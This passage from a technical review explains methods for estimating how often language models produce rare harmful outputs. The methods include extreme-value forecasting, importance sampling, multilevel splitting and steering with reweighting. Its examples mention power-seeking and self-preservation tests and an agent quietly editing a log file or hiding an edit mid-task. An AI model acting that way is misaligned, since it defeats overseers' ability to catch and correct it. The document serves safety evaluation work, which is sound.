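Wang and colleagues nevertheless made faster progress with a dictionary than with simpler methods, because it gave them a list of hypotheses to test. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still among the top 100. Someone reading that list could have suspected a problem without knowing what to look for. Testing whether the features caused the behavior still required prompts that bring it out.

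### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A lab can also estimate the probability of a behavior without using features at all. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in a test with one answer per query, but its elicitation probability is 0.001. The method uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger deployment:

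1. Draw $m$ queries from the same distribution as the queries expected in deployment, and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, let $S$ be the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line $\log S=a\psi+c$ by least squares.
4. For a deployment of $n$ queries, set $S=1/n$, read off the score, and convert it back with $p=e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

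The double logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities and keeps every forecast between 0 and 1. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high score falls almost linearly as the score rises.

On this line, $-\log p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line gives a probability of one in a million for the top 1% of queries and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so it falls by a third with each further step:

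| Queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 0.065 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries at the top. If the line gave 0.00003 instead of 0.0001 for 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.003, about a sixth as large.

The paper also forecasts the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the aggregate risk. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behavior, and it can be high even if no single query is dangerous. For example, if each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

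### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to $-\log p$.

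| | Fit to the ten highest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The new method was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of 50), so the other 28% of its forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average (a factor of about 3,000). A lab should therefore expect most forecasts to be useful and some to be very wrong, without being able to tell which. The paper lists uncertainty estimates as future work.

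The method did better on the share of queries above a threshold, with an average error of about 0.8 powers of ten compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal fit. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries had errors of 1.3 and 2.5.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a statement of how to make chlorine gas, because that takes only one forward pass. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and checked them for a keyword that gives useful information. The forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would exceed a probability of 0.5 in 75% of cases. For power-seeking and self-preservation, the researchers varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and used multiple-choice questions. Answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely.

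The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, the base versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sampling test. All date from 2024 and are far behind current models, so the error figures may not apply to newer ones. The deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, and the queries came from the same distribution in both. A real deployment may involve billions of queries from people who try another approach when one fails.

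### Estimating a one-in-a-billion output

Extrapolation is impossible when the behavior is so rare that even the riskiest test queries give it a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using a setting simple enough to check the estimates. The inputs are sequences of tokens drawn independently from a known distribution, such as Python code or English words. The model always outputs its most likely next token, and the task is to estimate how often that is a particular target token.

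The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, and targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The true probabilities came from running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for most targets to appear even once.

The first approach is importance sampling over inputs. It draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the target is more common, and weights each input that produces the target by its original probability divided by its new one. One version uses gradients to make tokens that favor the target more likely at each position. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that produce the target only in combination. Both versions give an estimate of zero if none of the inputs they sample produces the target.

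The second approach doesn't need such an input. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the output layer on many random inputs and rescaled them so that different directions were uncorrelated. They split each activation into two parts, one along a direction that favors the target and the other containing the remainder, then combined every first part with every remainder. From 65,000 inputs this gives about 4 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, as the expected count does for a pair of features, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

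Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the second approach because training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which searches for bad inputs and trains on them. A method that doesn't need to find those inputs might reduce failures that no search has uncovered.

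Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the recombination step with multilevel splitting. Their method gives each activation a score, the margin by which the target's logit exceeds the largest other logit. The score is negative for nearly all activations. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Raise the threshold and record the share of activations that still exceed it.
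2. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Move the copies around at random, following a distribution fitted to ordinary activations and rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.

When the threshold reaches zero, the product of the recorded shares is the estimate:

$$\hat p=\hat p_1\times\hat p_2\times\cdots\times\hat p_K.$$

If half the activations survive each round, thirty rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion, yet each round only has to estimate a probability of one half. The weak point is the fitted distribution, which may be wrong in the tails, and the method may reach activations that no real text produces.

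### Why the best method depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu tested their method on the same models and targets. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. Recombination's estimates were consistently too high, especially for the rarest targets. Multilevel splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from target to target.

Which method wins depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$ is

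$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. The squared error of the logarithm treats the two alike. Two invented methods show how this can reverse a ranking:

| Errors | Squared error of $\log_{10}$ | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always ten times too high | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Five times too high or too low, equally often | 0.49 | 1.60 |

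The second method is more accurate by the symmetric measure, but its underestimates make it less accurate by the other. Similarly, among the real methods, multilevel splitting had a lower squared log error than recombination for all three models, but recombination had a lower Itakura–Saito loss.

That loss is also infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real deployment. Parulekar and Liu instead propose a loss that stays finite:

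$$\int_p^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error. With $\varepsilon=0$, setting $\alpha=1.5$ penalizes them equally after adjusting for the size of $p$, and setting $\alpha=2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Multilevel splitting performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model when $\alpha$ was 1.5, while recombination performed best when $\alpha$ was 2.

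A lab deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably choose the higher value, for the same reason it might limit how far shrinkage can lower a dangerous feature's rate. A lab dividing reviewers among many suspected behaviors has more reason to weigh overestimates and underestimates equally, since overestimates would assign reviewers to the wrong behaviors.

The comparison is least reliable for the rarest targets. If a target has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain about four hits, so the estimate treated as the true probability has a relative standard error of nearly 50%. The setting, with at most four layers, independent input tokens and a single output token, is also very different from one in which an agent hides an edit halfway through a long task.

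### Joining the two approaches

Elicitation forecasting doesn't require a feature, but someone must have already named the behavior, and enough test queries must have a measurable chance of producing it. Measuring that chance is expensive for agents. Even a million transcripts, 1,000 for each of 1,000 tasks, can't distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 from zero on any single task. A feature may give a signal before the behavior appears, as the toxic persona feature did, but converting that signal into a probability requires known cases.

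Steering offers a way to combine them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer $x$ to a query $c$ by how much less likely it was under the original model:

$$\hat p(c)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i\mid c)}{P_{\text{steered}}(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i),$$

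where $h$ is 1 if a judge model calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In 500 attempts, one would expect 0.05 harmful answers. If steering raises the rate to 10%, one would expect 50, each with a weight of about 0.001, and the estimate is again one in 10,000.

On harmful requests to five open models, this method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates could change greatly with the wording of a request. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for one of 25 ordinary rewrites of the question. Some estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check against 10,000 brute-force samples.

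Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rewritten queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, which made the test easier. It was easier still if the random split put rewrites of the same question in both groups.

The work by Angell and colleagues is the closest so far to a combination of the two approaches. They computed their steering direction by subtracting the average activation on safe examples from the average on unsafe ones, rather than taking it from a dictionary, and they mention SAEs only as a possible alternative. No published study appears to have steered with a dictionary feature, reweighted the answers, and forecast the risk at deployment scale.

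An advantage of a dictionary feature would be that its direction is available even when the lab has no examples of the behavior. The weights would also correct for steering too strongly or too weakly, though this would add noise. But three other problems would remain.

The steered model has to produce the behavior in the same forms as the original model. If steering with feature A makes the model tell clumsy lies, while the original would quietly edit a log file, the sample will probably contain no such edits and the estimate will be too low. Mixing in some answers from the original model gives every form some chance of appearing, but that chance may be tiny.

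The judge also has to make errors less often than the behavior occurs. If it wrongly labels one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, the estimate can't fall much below one in 10,000, however many samples the lab takes.

The weights also become unstable over long transcripts, because each is a product over all the tokens. If the steered model made every token in a 10,000-token transcript just 0.1% more likely than the original did, the weight would be about 1 in 22,000. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by steering only the first part of an answer and letting the original model finish. They tested this on single answers but give only a formula for conversations with several turns.

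Using feature A to choose which tasks to sample would take less compute. One forward pass per task shows where the feature fires, and the lab could draw most of its samples from those tasks, since the forecast uses only the ten riskiest queries. It would still have to sample some tasks where A doesn't fire, because otherwise the forecast would leave out any dangerous tasks among them. A sensible first trial would use a behavior that occurs about once in 10,000 transcripts, which is common enough to check by brute force, and a feature chosen without looking at any examples of that behavior.
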